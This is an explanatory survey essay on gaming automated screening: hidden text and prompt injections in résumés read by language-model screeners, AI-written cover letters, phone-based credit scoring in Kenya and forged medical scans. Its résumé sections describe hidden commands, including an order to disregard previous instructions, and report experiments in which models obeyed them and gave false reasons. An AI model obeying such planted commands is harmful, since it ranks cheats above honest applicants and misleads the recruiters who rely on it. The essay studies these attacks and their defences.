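Few of the résumés contained hidden instructions, although Kingery also writes that they did. In 90.5% of the flagged résumés from the matching system, and 95.7% of those from the tracking systems, the hidden text was only professional content, most often a list of skills. Some applicants had copied the requirements from the job advertisement. The rest, about one résumé in 1,400, contained commands such as "Hire Me" or an order to disregard previous instructions.

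Hiding keywords in a résumé is a form of the good word attack. The applicant adds words that the screening system associates with suitable candidates, and hides them so that they don't spoil the page. The trick is older than language models. Résumés from 2019 already contained hidden skills, which would have been aimed at keyword searches. Zhang and colleagues suggest that keywords remain popular because many systems first sort a résumé into fields such as skills and education. That step may lose a hidden command, but it puts a hidden skill in the skills field.

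Most existing defences against prompt injection are poorly suited to hidden text in résumés. A list of programming tools looks the same in the extracted text whether or not the applicant hid it, so a detector has to examine the page as well. Researchers tested three general-purpose detectors on 10,000 résumés, 100 of which contained hidden text. Two found only 5 and 7 of the 100. The third found 87, but it also flagged more than nine in ten of the harmless résumés.

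### Why a survey found 41%

*An AI Trust Crisis* (2025), by the hiring software company Greenhouse, reports that 41% of 1,200 job seekers surveyed in the United States admitted to using prompt injections. Of those who had not, 52% were considering it. Yet a month earlier, The Star had reported Greenhouse's own estimate that 1% of the résumés it reviewed in the first half of 2025 contained a trick.

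Part of the gap exists because the survey counts people and the other studies count résumés. The survey would count someone who hid text in one application out of 40 as a user. If 41% of applicants did that, about 1% of résumés would contain hidden text. But people tend to reuse a résumé, so the difference in counting is unlikely to explain the whole fortyfold gap.

Respondents may also have understood the question differently. Greenhouse's announcement describes prompt injections as hidden text designed to bypass AI filters, but it does not give the wording of the question. Someone who had asked ChatGPT to add keywords from the job advertisement to the visible text of a résumé might have answered yes.

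In the same survey, 22% of US hiring managers said they had caught applicants hiding prompts in résumés, which fits the lower figure better. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, a manager who checks 25 has a 22% chance of finding at least one. If close to 41% did, almost every manager who checked would have found some, though many managers may never check.

The staffing firm ManpowerGroup told the New York Times that it detects hidden text in about 10% of the résumés it scans with AI, which falls between the other two figures. It may be counting accidental hidden text, which Zhang and colleagues tried to exclude. That can explain only part of the difference, because their first detector's rules flagged roughly 2% of résumés as suspicious before the language model discarded the accidents. The counts of actual résumés are better evidence of how common the practice is than the survey, which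 mainly suggests that many job seekers are willing to try it.

### Whether it works

Zhang and colleagues did not test whether the hidden text helped anyone, partly to avoid harming real applicants. The Star's story describes a graduate who sent her normal résumé to about 60 employers and got one interview. After adding hidden prompts, she applied for about 30 jobs, got six interviews and was hired. But applicants who succeed have more reason to talk about it, and she may have applied for different jobs the second time. Fortune (2024) had earlier quoted a ManpowerGroup executive who gave no data but thought white text might account for 10% or 15% of the difference between an accepted résumé and a rejected one.

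*Prompt Injection in Automated Résumé Screening with Large Language Models* (Baxi, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a controlled experiment in which two models, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-4o-mini, ranked pools of ten synthetic résumés for an IT support job. In some pools, all ten candidates had five years of experience. In others, half had ten years and half had five. The researchers added one sentence to one résumé, either praising the candidate ("This is an exceptionally well-qualified candidate") or commanding the model to rate the candidate above all others, whatever the résumé contained. The table shows how many places the résumé rose on average over 100 rounds.

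| Candidate with the added sentence | Model | Praise | Command |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of ten equals | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 4.2 | 4.1 |
| One of ten equals | GPT-4o-mini | 0.6 | 2.4 |
| Stronger candidate in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |
| Stronger candidate in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.1 | 1.0 |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool | DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.0 | 6.5 |
| Weaker candidate in a mixed pool | GPT-4o-mini | 0.0 | 2.6 |

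A candidate picked at random from ten equal candidates ranks 5.5 on average, so the largest possible average gain, from moving to first place every time, is 4.5 places. With DeepSeek-V3.2, one sentence of praise produced nearly that gain. Praise had little effect on GPT-4o-mini, but the model often followed the command.

Baxi and colleagues write that weaker candidates occasionally passed stronger ones, but the averages suggest that this was routine for DeepSeek-V3.2 with the command. The five weaker candidates cannot have started lower than eighth place on average. If the sentence was added for each of them in turn, a gain of 6.5 places put them between first and second on average, ahead of nearly all the candidates with twice their experience.

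The gains shrank as more candidates added the sentence, and they were close to zero once about eight of the ten had done so. This is partly because ten candidates share ten places, so the average gain has to be zero if they all use the same trick. But candidates who don't use it still lose places. If the sentence always works and five of ten equal candidates add it, those five take the top five places, and the honest candidates fall from an average of 5.5 to 8. If nine add it, the tenth comes last. An applicant who expects the others to cheat therefore has a reason to cheat too.

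Real applicants are still far from that point. If 1% of résumés contain hidden text, about nine in ten pools of ten candidates have none, and nearly all the rest have exactly one, which is when a cheat gains the most. The limit applies only to rankings. A system that scores each résumé separately and passes everyone above a threshold could let all the cheats through.

### Newer models

Such simple tricks also work on some models newer than GPT-4o-mini, which dates from 2024. In *Can AI Judge You?* (November 2026), Roy, Majumdar and Deb tested four newer models whose weights are public: MiniMax-M3, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Nemotron-3-Ultra and GPT-OSS-120B. They hid three kinds of text in résumés. One ordered the model to shortlist the candidate, another claimed that a manager had waived the missing qualifications, and the third asked the model to accept related experience as sufficient. Without protection,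 three of the four models frequently complied.

In tests that included unauthorised requests from staff as well as hidden text, Roy and colleagues found 93 cases in which an attack reversed the model's decision. In all 93, the model's stated reasons also contained new errors or contradictions. The model might, for example, list a missing qualification as met, and a recruiter who read the explanation but not the résumé could easily believe it.

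Neither experiment tested hidden lists of skills, the most common kind of hidden text in real résumés, but another part of Roy and colleagues' study gives an idea of what effect they might have. The researchers added evidence of three preferred qualifications to otherwise identical résumés. Three of the models then gave a higher average score out of 100 in all 14 jobs tested, and Nemotron-3-Ultra did so in nine. The additions were in ordinary type, but hidden text would be no different to a model that receives only the extracted text. The additions changed shortlisting rates much less often than scores, partly because many of these résumés were already passing.

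In the same tests, the models' verdicts could be unreliable even without manipulation. All four models picked the stronger of two résumés more often when it came second. MiniMax-M3 shortlisted an applicant for a software job in every run, even after the researchers removed three required qualifications from the résumé.

Anyone whose document goes to a language model can try the same thing. Zhang and colleagues mention that in 2025 some researchers used prompt injection in their papers to manipulate peer review, in which other researchers judge whether a paper deserves publication. A hidden instruction doesn't affect a reviewer who reads the paper, so it helps only if the reviewer leaves the judging to a model. Tianlong Chen, one of Zhang's co-authors, told Kingery that electronic exams and visa applications could face similar attacks.

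### What cheap cover letters did to human judges

White text doesn't work on people who read applications themselves, but language models have made their job harder in another way. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) studied coding jobs on Freelancer.com, where employers post small jobs and freelancers apply with a short written proposal and a price. They used a language model to measure how closely each proposal was tailored to the job, and click data to measure how long the freelancer spent on the proposal.

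Before language models came into wide use, employers were willing to pay more for tailored proposals. A one-standard-deviation increase in tailoring raised a worker's chance of being hired as much as a $26 price cut did, in a market where prices ran from $30 to $250. Employers had good reason to value tailoring, because workers who sent tailored proposals had spent more time on them and were more likely to complete the job.

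In April 2023 the site introduced a tool that writes proposals with AI. Among proposals written with the tool, the more tailored ones came from workers who had spent less time on them. After language models became common, tailoring no longer predicted whether a hired worker would finish the job, and employers became much less willing to pay for tailored proposals.

To estimate the effect on hiring, Galdin and Silbert built a mathematical model of the market as it was before language models, then simulated the same market with no informative proposals. In the simulation, employers hired workers in the top fifth of ability 19% less often and workers in the bottom fifth 14% more often. Average wages fell by 5%. Employers were better off by less than 1%, because lower wages made up for weaker workers. Workers as a group were about 4% worse off.

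These percentages come from a simulation, not observed hiring. The simulation assumes that proposals lost all their value and that nothing replaced them. It also uses estimates of workers' abilities based on their prices and effort. The observed changes before and after 2023 are firmer evidence that the proposals stopped being informative, although language models may have changed the jobs and the workers at the same time.

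### A signal that anyone can produce

Economists explain the value of a tailored letter with Michael Spence's 1973 theory of signalling. A signal is informative if sending it takes good candidates less effort than weak ones. Suppose a tailored letter takes a good programmer one hour and a weak one three, because the weak one struggles to understand the job. If the chance of being hired is worth two hours of work, only the good programmer writes the letter, so an employer can learn something from it even if its content is unremarkable. Once a language model can write the letter in seconds, both programmers send one, and it no longer helps the employer tell them apart.

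A spam filter's weights show the same loss. Suppose 80% of good applicants and 20% of weak ones used to send a tailored letter. The letter's weight as evidence of a good applicant was the natural logarithm of 80/20, or about 1.4. If 90% of both groups now send one, the ratio is 1 and the weight is zero. The innocent words in the spammer's email lost their value in the same way once they appeared as often in spam as in legitimate mail. A hidden list of skills also loses its value if everyone adds one.

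The employers on Freelancer.com stopped relying on a feature that was no longer informative, as a retrained filter does. The feature could then no longer mislead them, but ignoring it did not help them identify good workers. Similarly, when Jorgensen and colleagues' spam filter ignored innocent words altogether, nobody could use those words to fool it, but it missed much more spam.

A hidden command in a résumé succeeds only if the model treats that text as an instruction. It provides no evidence, true or false, about the candidate. Better software can in principle fix this problem completely, but no software can make letters informative again once they are easy to write.

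### Remedies

The most direct remedy for hidden text of any kind is to score only what a person can see on the page. An employer can read the text from a picture of the résumé, as Microsoft's mail filter can do with a message, or compare the picture with the extracted text. HireEZ now uses both of Zhang and colleagues' detectors in its products. Applicants can still lie in visible text, but a recruiter or interviewer can notice those lies.

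Commands need a further defence, because an applicant could also put one in visible text. Roy and colleagues tried warning the model that the résumé was evidence and not a source of instructions. They also marked the résumé's text, for instance by replacing every space with a special character. The warning alone stopped every attack on GPT-OSS-120B, and the warning and marking together greatly reduced the attacks' success with MiniMax-M3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. In their introduction, Roy and colleagues report a fall from about 96% to below 6%, but this cannot hold for every model, since Nemotron-3-Ultra kept obeying the commands even when the text was marked. None of this would help against hidden keywords, because keywords are the kind of evidence the model is supposed to use.

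Some recruiters punish the practice, including one in North Carolina who told the New York Times that she finds hidden text almost every week and rejects every candidate whose résumé contains it. If software automatically rejected candidates using the first of Zhang and colleagues' detectors, about one in seven of the people it rejected would have done nothing wrong. Others might not know that their résumé contains hidden text, since, as Chen pointed out, some applicants may have used a template that already had it.

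In *Two Tickets are Better than One*, Cohen, Hsieh and colleagues (2025) studied visible text that AI has polished. They found that better models give applicants a bigger advantage. For a product manager job, rewriting by GPT-4o or Claude 3.5 Sonnet raised the scores of résumés from people in a different occupation to the level of product managers' unedited résumés. Cheaper models such as GPT-3.5 helped much less. Rewriting a résumé a second time changed little.

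Cohen and colleagues propose that the employer run every résumé through its own good language model, score the original and the rewritten version, and keep the higher score. An applicant who has already used a good model gains almost nothing from the second rewriting, while one who wrote the résumé alone catches up. They prove that, under certain conditions, this narrows the gap between the two groups without increasing the number of qualified people rejected. One condition is that rewriting changes a résumé's style but not its facts.

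They tested the method on 520 résumés from designers and project managers, with a threshold chosen to let through as few unqualified people as possible. Half the applicants could use GPT-4o and the other half had no AI.

| Job | Scoring | Qualified applicants accepted | Advantage of those with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer | Submitted résumé only | 22% | 27 points |
| Designer | Better of two versions | 38% | 1 point |
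| Project manager | Submitted résumé only | 11% | 10 points |
| Project manager | Better of two versions | 14% | 5 points |

When the second group had GPT-4o-mini, which was free at the time, the gap was already small and the method made little difference. "Qualified" here means only that the person's occupation matched the job, and the scoring program compared words. The method also doesn't protect against hidden text. An employer's model that rewrote the extracted text might even turn a hidden list of skills into a visible one.

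Giving every application the same polish is fairer because it makes style irrelevant, but it can't restore the information that careful writing used to give employers. To get that information, employers need evidence that is still harder for weak candidates to produce than for strong ones, such as a supervised work sample. In Greenhouse's survey, 39% of US hiring managers said they were already holding more interviews in person to check that applicants were genuine. These interviews take time for both sides, and an employer with thousands of applicants cannot interview them all.

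### One screening system, many employers

An applicant whom one employer wrongly rejects can usually try another, but this helps less if both use the same software. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied about 4.2 million applications from 3.4 million people to 156 employers, all screened by one company, pymetrics, between 2018 and 2022. Applicants played online games that measured traits such as willingness to take risks. A model for each job then recommended them or not, and employers typically rejected those it did not recommend. Game results stayed valid for 330 days, so a bad result could also count against someone in later applications.

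Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were not recommended for any. The models rejected 41.8% of applications on average, so if each decision had been independent and equally strict, only about 3% of people would have been rejected all four times. Bommasani and colleagues made a more careful comparison, using each position's actual rejection rate, and also found more people rejected from every position they applied for than chance would produce. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model, so a rejection at one guaranteed a rejection at the other.

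Some of this excess would occur without shared software. Several competent employers are likely to reject a person poorly suited to a type of work, even if they all judge separately. Bommasani and colleagues point to an earlier experiment that sent 83,000 fictional applications to 108 large US companies and found that rejections did match chance. But the fictional applicants were designed to be about equally appealing, so the companies had few differences in quality to agree on. The comparison therefore cannot show how much of the agreement among pymetrics' models came from sharing a vendor.

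The researchers also had pymetrics score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. Every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52 of them. But because the models' decisions were not independent, applicants would have had to apply for 25 suitable positions, rather than 10, to bring the risk of being rejected for all of them below 0.1%.

The study's reasoning also applies to a flaw in a shared résumé screener, although the study does not cover manipulation and hidden words would do nothing in a game. Suppose a hidden sentence fools one screening system in five, and an applicant uses it in ten applications. It works twice on average, whether the ten employers use unrelated systems or all use the same one. The chance that it works at least once is 89% with unrelated systems but only 20% with a shared system, where it works either all ten times or never.

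An applicant can gain more by learning what fools a screening system when ten employers share it. Once a trick works on one employer, the applicant knows it will work on the other nine, and a video about it is useful to everyone who applies to any of them. If the employers used unrelated systems, the applicant would learn little about the others from one success. Lowd and Meek made the same point about spammers, who can justify sending more test messages to a large email provider than to a small one. Honest applicants who lose their place to the trick at one employer also lose it at the others.

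A shared system has one advantage in common with large mail providers. The vendor sees far more applications than any single employer, so it can notice a new trick sooner and block it for all its customers at once. But it may learn of the trick much later than a mail provider would. Users report spam within minutes of it reaching the inbox, while an employer may take months to realise it hired the wrong person, and hardly ever learns that someone it rejected would have been better.

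## Credit scores from phone behaviour in Kenya

In Kenya, digital credit apps collect data on applicants' calls, texts, movements and social media use, and a model trained on earlier borrowers turns the data into a credit score. To get a loan, an applicant may therefore have to change their daily habits, which takes much longer than adding words to a résumé. *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2025) cites a 2018 estimate that 27% of Kenyan adults had an outstanding loan of this kind. The loans are typically about $5.

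If a lender gives higher scores to people who make many calls because they tend to repay, an applicant can raise their score by making more calls. Björkegren and colleagues retell a 2015 Bloomberg story about a swindler who used 30 SIM cards to generate phone records and spent several months studying which records led to loans. He then took $30,000 from the lender in one day and vanished. Lowd and Meek's simulated spammer learned about a filter in a similar way, by testing which messages it let through.

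### When the lender publishes the rule

Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe such situations as a game between a Jury and a Contestant. The Jury, here the lender, chooses a classifier. The Contestant, here the applicant, knows the classifier and can change their features before it judges them. The applicant makes a change if

gain from a better verdict > cost of the change

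The lender wants the rule that will be most accurate after applicants have reacted to it. The lender moves first, as the designer of the classifier does in Brückner and Scheffer's spam game.

Suppose 100 people apply for a loan that is worth 10 to each of them, and 50 of them would repay it. The lender can look at two features. Of those who would repay, 45 make at least 20 calls a week, compared with 5 of the others. Of those who would repay, 40 have had the same phone number for two years, compared with 10 of the others. Making extra calls costs an applicant 2, while getting an old number costs 15.

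| Published rule | Correct decisions on old data | Who changes | Correct decisions after publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lend to people who make 20 calls a week | 90 of 100 | All 50 who make fewer calls | 50 of 100 |
| Lend to people with a two-year-old number | 80 of 100 | Nobody | 80 of 100 |

The number of calls an applicant makes predicts repayment better than the age of their phone number, but only until the lender uses it to decide who gets a loan. Then everyone makes the 20 calls needed for approval, and the lender approves all 50 people who will default. The age of the phone number continues to predict repayment because changing it costs more than the loan is worth.

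A lender who keeps retraining on the latest data will alternate between the two rules, for the same reason that Dalvi and colleagues' repeated spam game never reached a stable outcome. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a similar case, choosing how hard behaviour was to change so that manipulation would be a serious problem. An ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and about 4,200 once people reacted. Retraining reduced this to about 1,500, the next retraining raised it to 4,200 again, and the rule was still alternating after 1,000 rounds. A rule that anticipated the reaction had an error of 7.3 on the old data and 6.9 in use.

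Finding the best rule is NP-hard in general. Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for "separable" costs, where the cost of changing features is roughly a value assigned to the new features minus a value assigned to the old ones. For other costs, *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that even finding a rule that no small adjustment would improve can be intractable, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard.

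### An experiment with 1,557 phone owners

To anticipate how applicants will react, a lender has to know how hard it is for them to change each behaviour. Björkegren and colleagues measured this in Nairobi and then tested a rule based on the measurements. They know of no earlier test of such a rule on people who were actually manipulating their behaviour. They called a 2020 version of the paper *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning* and have since replaced "proof" with "robust".

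The researchers worked with the Busara Center, a research organisation in Nairobi, to recruit 1,557 adults who owned smartphones. Each participant installed an app called Smart Sensing, which recorded more than 1,000 features of phone use, including the timing of calls and texts, the apps in use and the battery level. Financial regulations prevented the researchers from making loans, so the app instead paid participants for using their phones like a certain kind of person.

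Every Wednesday the app gave each participant a "challenge" for the coming week. Some challenges required no change in behaviour, which gave the researchers a record of ordinary phone use. In other weeks the app paid for a single behaviour, such as 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for every incoming call. The researchers varied the behaviour and the amount at random, and sometimes deducted money instead.

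In the last phase, from November 2019 to January 2020, the app offered participants up to 1,000 shillings if it guessed that they fit a target, such as being a high-income earner. It based its guess on a weighted sum of phone behaviours, and a higher sum earned more. The other targets were intelligence, marital status, technical skill, and four measures of how much people used their phones or how many people they contacted. Some participants learned only the target. Others also saw the formula and a calculator that showed how much different numbers of calls and texts would earn.

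### What it costs to change a habit

The researchers assumed that the cost of a change grows with its square:

cost = ½ × c × (change in behaviour)²

The number c is high for behaviours that are hard to change. If the app pays w cents for each extra call, a participant gains by making more calls until the next one costs more than it earns, which happens at

change in behaviour = w / c

The researchers had set w and could see how much behaviour changed, so they could calculate c. The last column of the table shows the formula's result for a payment of one cent.

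| Behaviour in a week | c | Expected increase at one cent each |
|---|---|---|
| Texts sent | 0.035 | 29 |
| Texts sent or received in the evening | 0.057 | 18 |
| Calls made | 0.48 | 2.1 |
| Calls received | 1.11 | 0.9 |
| Different people who text the participant | 6.04 | 0.2 |

Sending a text is cheaper than making a call, and both are easier than getting someone else to call. More complicated features, such as average call length, barely changed. The individual estimates are rough. In a direct comparison, each extra cent per text led to an estimated 24.5 more texts, but the margin of error included no increase. The evidence that people respond to payments is much stronger when the researchers consider several behaviours together.

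People also differed in how easily they could change their phone behaviour. Those who described their technical skills as advanced found it 9% easier on average. Taking all differences into account, someone at the 90th percentile of ability to game the algorithm found it twice as easy as someone at the 10th.

Differences in how much borrowers change their behaviour harm a credit score more than the average change does. Suppose one borrower normally makes 20 calls a week and another makes 24. If both add 10, the lender can still tell them apart. If the first adds 10 and the second adds only 5, their order reverses, with the first making 30 calls and the second 29. A robust rule therefore gives less weight to behaviours that some people can change much more than other people can.

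### Two rules for recognising high earners

The standard rule came from LASSO, a common method that fits weights to past data and drops features that add little. The robust rule used the same data but chose the weights that would work best after participants had reacted. Both used at most three features so that the formula would fit on a small screen. These are the rules for income, in cents:

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
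|---|---|---|
| Starting amount | 301 | 305 |
| Each call made | +0.63 | +0.54 |
| Each text sent | −0.40 | −0.11 |
| Each text received | +0.07 | not used |
| Each text sent or received in the evening | not used | −0.12 |

High earners made more calls and sent fewer texts. The robust rule keeps most of the weight on calls but cuts the weight on sent texts by nearly three quarters, because people can easily change how many texts they send.

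Participants who knew only that the app was meant to identify high earners tended to guess wrong, making slightly fewer calls and sending more texts. Those who saw the formula made 13.7 more calls and sent 17.5 fewer texts on average, though both estimates are imprecise. Across all targets, 75% of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when people saw the formula, compared with 39% when they did not.

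### What disclosure cost

The researchers compared the payment each participant received with the one they should have received given their true income, marital status or other characteristic. The table shows the typical error (the square root of the average squared difference) across all eight targets.

| | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary behaviour, no reward for changing | $3.66 | $3.74 |
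| Reward offered, formula hidden | $3.78 | $3.71 |
| Reward offered, formula shown | $4.64 | $4.13 |

The standard rule was slightly better on ordinary behaviour, but showing people the formula increased its error by 23%. If an operator switched to the robust rule when disclosing the formula, the error would be only 9.3% higher than that of the hidden standard rule, avoiding 59% of the increase caused by disclosure. The robust rule's error is about 11% higher when disclosed than when hidden.

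When both formulas were shown, the robust rule's error was 11% lower than the standard rule's, which is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.021). For income alone, the difference was 5% and could easily be due to chance (p = 0.495).

The 23% does not measure the effect of transparency in general. In the online appendix, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) say they preferred targets for which the two rules differed noticeably, and that such targets may be unusually sensitive to manipulation. Half of the targets were also measures of phone use or contacts. Someone can look like a frequent texter by sending more texts, but looking rich is harder. When the target was income, disclosure raised the standard rule's error only from $3.55 to $3.68.

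The rules were also poor predictors to begin with. Phone behaviour explained only about 3% of the variation in income or intelligence, which the researchers attribute to a small, fairly uniform sample and a short observation period. The correct payment for intelligence was 0 or 1,000 shillings, depending on whether the person scored above the median on a test. Paying everyone 500 shillings would have produced an error of $5.00, and the researchers expected the standard rule to produce an error of $4.97 on ordinary behaviour. A commercial lender whose score predicts repayment well has more accuracy to lose.

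Real borrowers also have more time to learn than the participants, who faced a new challenge every week. The swindler with 30 SIM cards had months to study one lender. The researchers also never hid a target's formula from anyone who had already seen it. The experiment therefore tested secrecy under close to ideal conditions, and a lender's hidden rule might do worse than the table suggests.

### Why the robust rule worked

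The model of behaviour greatly overestimated the standard rule's error after disclosure, predicting $7.78 when the actual figure was $4.64. For the robust rule it predicted $4.02, close to the actual $4.13. Björkegren and colleagues conclude that their method works by avoiding weights that encourage manipulation, even when it cannot predict how much manipulation there would be. *Beyond Rational Illusion* (2026) cites other recent evidence that people's manipulation differs substantially from what a model of rational applicants predicts.

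A lender could also drop the features that are easiest to change, but in the researchers' simulations this sometimes made predictions worse, as ignoring innocent words did for Jorgensen and colleagues' spam filter. In a simulation with the Kenyan costs, retraining nearly matched the robust rule after about four rounds, then got worse. When the task was to predict intelligence, retraining eventually did worse than never retraining.

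Measuring how hard each habit was to change took 19 weeks and many small payments. To see whether a lender could skip this step, the researchers asked 171 people, mostly online workers in the United States, to predict how Kenyans would respond to payments. They thought texts would be only slightly easier to change than calls, but texts were about 14 times easier. Even so, in simulations a rule based on these guesses achieved about four fifths of the robust rule's improvement for income, though none of it for intelligence. A rough idea of which habits are easy to change may therefore be enough in some cases.

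The experiment is better evidence about how people react to a formula than about lending. Nobody had to repay anything, and the data are from 2019 and early 2020. Even the 2025 version of the paper relies on the Bloomberg story and a 2017 American Banker article about fraud against online lenders for evidence that people manipulate actual lenders. Neither source is recent enough to show how common the practice is among borrowers today.

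### Gaming and improvement

A 2018 survey in Kenya and Tanzania, cited by Björkegren and colleagues, found that getting larger digital loans was one of the top five reasons people gave for saving in their mobile accounts. People who save for this reason may be trying to influence a score, but their savings also make them better able to repay. Paying bills on time to raise a credit score may likewise make someone a safer borrower.

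Miller, Milli and Hardt (2020), in *Strategic Classification Is Causal Modeling in Disguise*, class a change in behaviour as improvement if it affects the outcome the lender cares about, and as gaming if it affects only the score. Making extra calls to look rich is gaming, because the calls do not raise the caller's income.

In practice, gaming a score can be hard to distinguish from improving the behaviour it is meant to measure. *Anticipating Gaming to Incentivize Improvement* (2025) cites consumer guides to two ways of raising a credit score. In piggybacking, a person with a good payment history adds someone else to their credit card account. The history then counts for both, so the second person's score rises although their own habits have not changed. With a credit-builder account, the borrower pays instalments on a small loan and usually gets the money only at the end. This may teach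 the borrower to pay regularly or just create a record of payments.

Past data cannot show why people who pay bills on time default less. Paying on time may keep their debts manageable, or careful people may be more likely both to pay bills on time and to repay loans. If carefulness is the whole explanation, a careless person who starts paying on time to raise their score will be no less likely to default. Miller and colleagues prove that designing a rule to encourage improvement requires solving this kind of causal problem. A lender could solve it with an experiment, for instance by rewarding a random group of borrowers for paying bills on time and checking whether they default less than other borrowers.

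A lender that knows which behaviour it wants can choose weights that make that behaviour the cheapest way to get a good score. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2020) study this problem in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* Suppose a lender measures each applicant's payment record and how much debt they have paid off. Spending $10 on repaying debt raises both measures by 1 point, while spending it on piggybacking raises the payment record by 2 points and leaves the debt measure unchanged. If the lender scores only the payment record, piggybacking earns more points for the same money. If it also counts debt repayment, at twice the weight of the payment record, repaying earns 3 points and piggybacking still earns 2.

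This works only if the behaviours affect the measures differently. If piggybacking raised both measures by 2 points, no set of positive weights would make repayment the better choice, and the lender would need another measure. Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that if some rule that rewards higher measures can produce the behaviour the lender wants, a weighted sum can too.

Neither the original model nor the Kenyan experiment allows for people genuinely improving in response to a rule. Hardt and colleagues judge accuracy against the features people had before they changed anything. In Kenya, the researchers recorded each participant's income and other characteristics beforehand, so any change in behaviour could only be gaming. Disclosing a rule could do less harm where some people respond by becoming safer borrowers, and might even help.

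### Who bears the cost of a robust rule

In the example with 100 applicants, the rule based on phone numbers makes more correct decisions after publication, but it is harder on people who would repay. Milli, Miller and colleagues (2019), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, measure this burden as the average cost to these people of qualifying for a loan. Under the rule based on calls, 5 of the 50 people who would repay have to make extra calls, at a cost of 2 per person, which averages 0.2 across the 50. Under the rule based on phone numbers, 10 of them would need an older number, at a cost of 15 per person, which averages 3. The loan is worth only 10 to each of them, so all ten go without it.

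Milli and colleagues prove that this trade-off holds generally in their model. When a lender raises its threshold to guard against gaming, it becomes more accurate but puts a heavier burden on people who would have repaid.

The burden is also unequal if some people find it harder to change their behaviour than others. Hu, Immorlica and Vaughan (2019) analyse this case in *The Disparate Effects of Strategic Manipulation*. Suppose good borrowers naturally make at least 20 calls a week and bad borrowers make fewer. To get a loan, some people would add up to 10 calls, but others can afford only 5. If the lender requires 30 calls, it judges the first group correctly but rejects good borrowers in the second group who naturally make 20 to 24. If it requires 25, it judges the second group correctly but accepts bad borrowers in the first group who naturally make 15 to 19. Any threshold in between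 produces some of both errors, and both favour the people who can change more easily.

Hu and colleagues show that helping the second group, for example by paying for some of their calls, can backfire. In some cases the lender responds to the subsidy by raising the threshold so far that both groups end up worse off.

One reply to the objection is that honest borrowers are also harmed when a lender does nothing about gaming. The rule based on calls approves all 50 people who will default, and a lender with such losses would have to charge everyone more or stop lending. The ten honest people whom the other rule rejects would then gain little from the rule based on calls. But this does not make the burden on them fair, since they are rejected because of other people's gaming.

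Another reply is that a robust rule does not have to raise the threshold. The Kenyan rule mainly reduced the weights on easily changed behaviours, which gives everyone less reason to change. With the income rules and the measured costs, the formula above implies that a typical participant would spend effort worth about 2.7 cents a week on gaming under the standard rule and 0.6 cents under the robust one, a fall of more than three quarters. Both amounts are tiny because the weights are small. However, smaller weights also bring people's payments closer together, so someone who really has a high income gets less credit for it.

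When some people can change their behaviour more easily than others, the harm also depends on who those people are. If good borrowers can change more easily than bad ones, the change itself helps to identify them, just as a tailored cover letter once helped to identify good applicants. Björkegren and colleagues simulated such a case and found that manipulation made even the ordinary rule more accurate. In Nairobi, though, technical skill was the characteristic that best explained who could change easily. A lender that rewards technical skill will favour people who are good with phones, whether or not they repay.

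## Altered medical scans and billing codes

Few of the experiments so far gave the same manipulated input to both software and human experts. Medical researchers have done this several times, because radiologists and diagnostic programs look for the same diseases in the same scans.

*CT-GAN* (Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues, 2019) introduces a program that adds lung tumours to CT scans (three-dimensional X-ray images) or removes them. The program cuts a small cube out of the scan, blanks the middle and uses a neural network to fill the gap to match the surrounding tissue. It then adds noise like the scanner's and pastes the cube back. A network trained on tumours fills the gap with a tumour, and one trained on scans with only tiny harmless nodules fills it with healthy-looking tissue. Each network was trained against a second network that learned to distinguish its output from real tissue.

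### Three radiologists and a detection program

The researchers added tumours to 30 scans, removed tumours from another 30 and left 20 untouched. They gave all 80 to three radiologists and to the software that had won a 2017 competition for diagnosing lung cancer. The radiologists, who had two, five and seven years of experience, did not know about the changes. The researchers then told them about the attack and gave them another 20 scans, half of them altered.

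| | Radiologists before the warning | Radiologists after the warning |
|---|---|---|
| Added tumours diagnosed as cancer | 99% | 60% |
| Patients with removed tumours diagnosed as healthy | 94% | 87% |

The paper reports that the software was wrong about every altered scan. Its detailed results give somewhat lower error rates for scans with tumours removed, 90% for the radiologists who had not been warned and 87% for the software. By either set of figures, the radiologists did about as badly as the software, although both made almost no mistakes on the untouched scans.

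The figures after the warning come from only five scans of each kind, so 60% means 9 of 15 readings and 87% means 13 of 15. The warning helped more with added tumours, perhaps because a radiologist can examine a suspicious tumour but has nothing to examine where one is missing. One of the three radiologists also noticed a pattern that revealed several fakes. But the warned radiologists mistook some real tumours for fakes.

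The quality of the forgery affected whether radiologists detected it. When the researchers simply pasted in tumours cut from other scans, one of the radiologists identified all ten fakes but also rejected three of ten real tumours.

Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021) did a similar experiment with mammograms in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*. Their alterations caused a diagnostic program to misclassify 69% of the images it had originally classified correctly. Five breast radiologists spotted between 29% and 71% of the fakes. The two results are hard to compare because the radiologists judged only whether each image was real and did not make a diagnosis.

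Zhou and colleagues then showed the radiologists 100 real images next to their altered versions. Two of the five got better at spotting fakes and two stayed about the same. The least experienced got worse, spotting 27% of the fakes, down from 44%. One of the two who improved also got worse at recognising real images, falling from 65% to 49%.

### X-rays from general-purpose image generators

Newer studies use images that anyone with access to a commercial AI model could make. *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026), a news release from the Radiological Society of North America, describes a test of 17 radiologists in six countries on 264 X-rays, half of them fake. When the radiologists did not know the study's purpose, only 41% noticed that some of the images were AI-generated. Once they knew, they told real from fake with 75% accuracy. Four AI models, including GPT-5 and Gemini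 2.5 Pro, scored between 57% and 85% on the fakes made with ChatGPT, about the same range as the individual radiologists. More experienced radiologists did no better than others.

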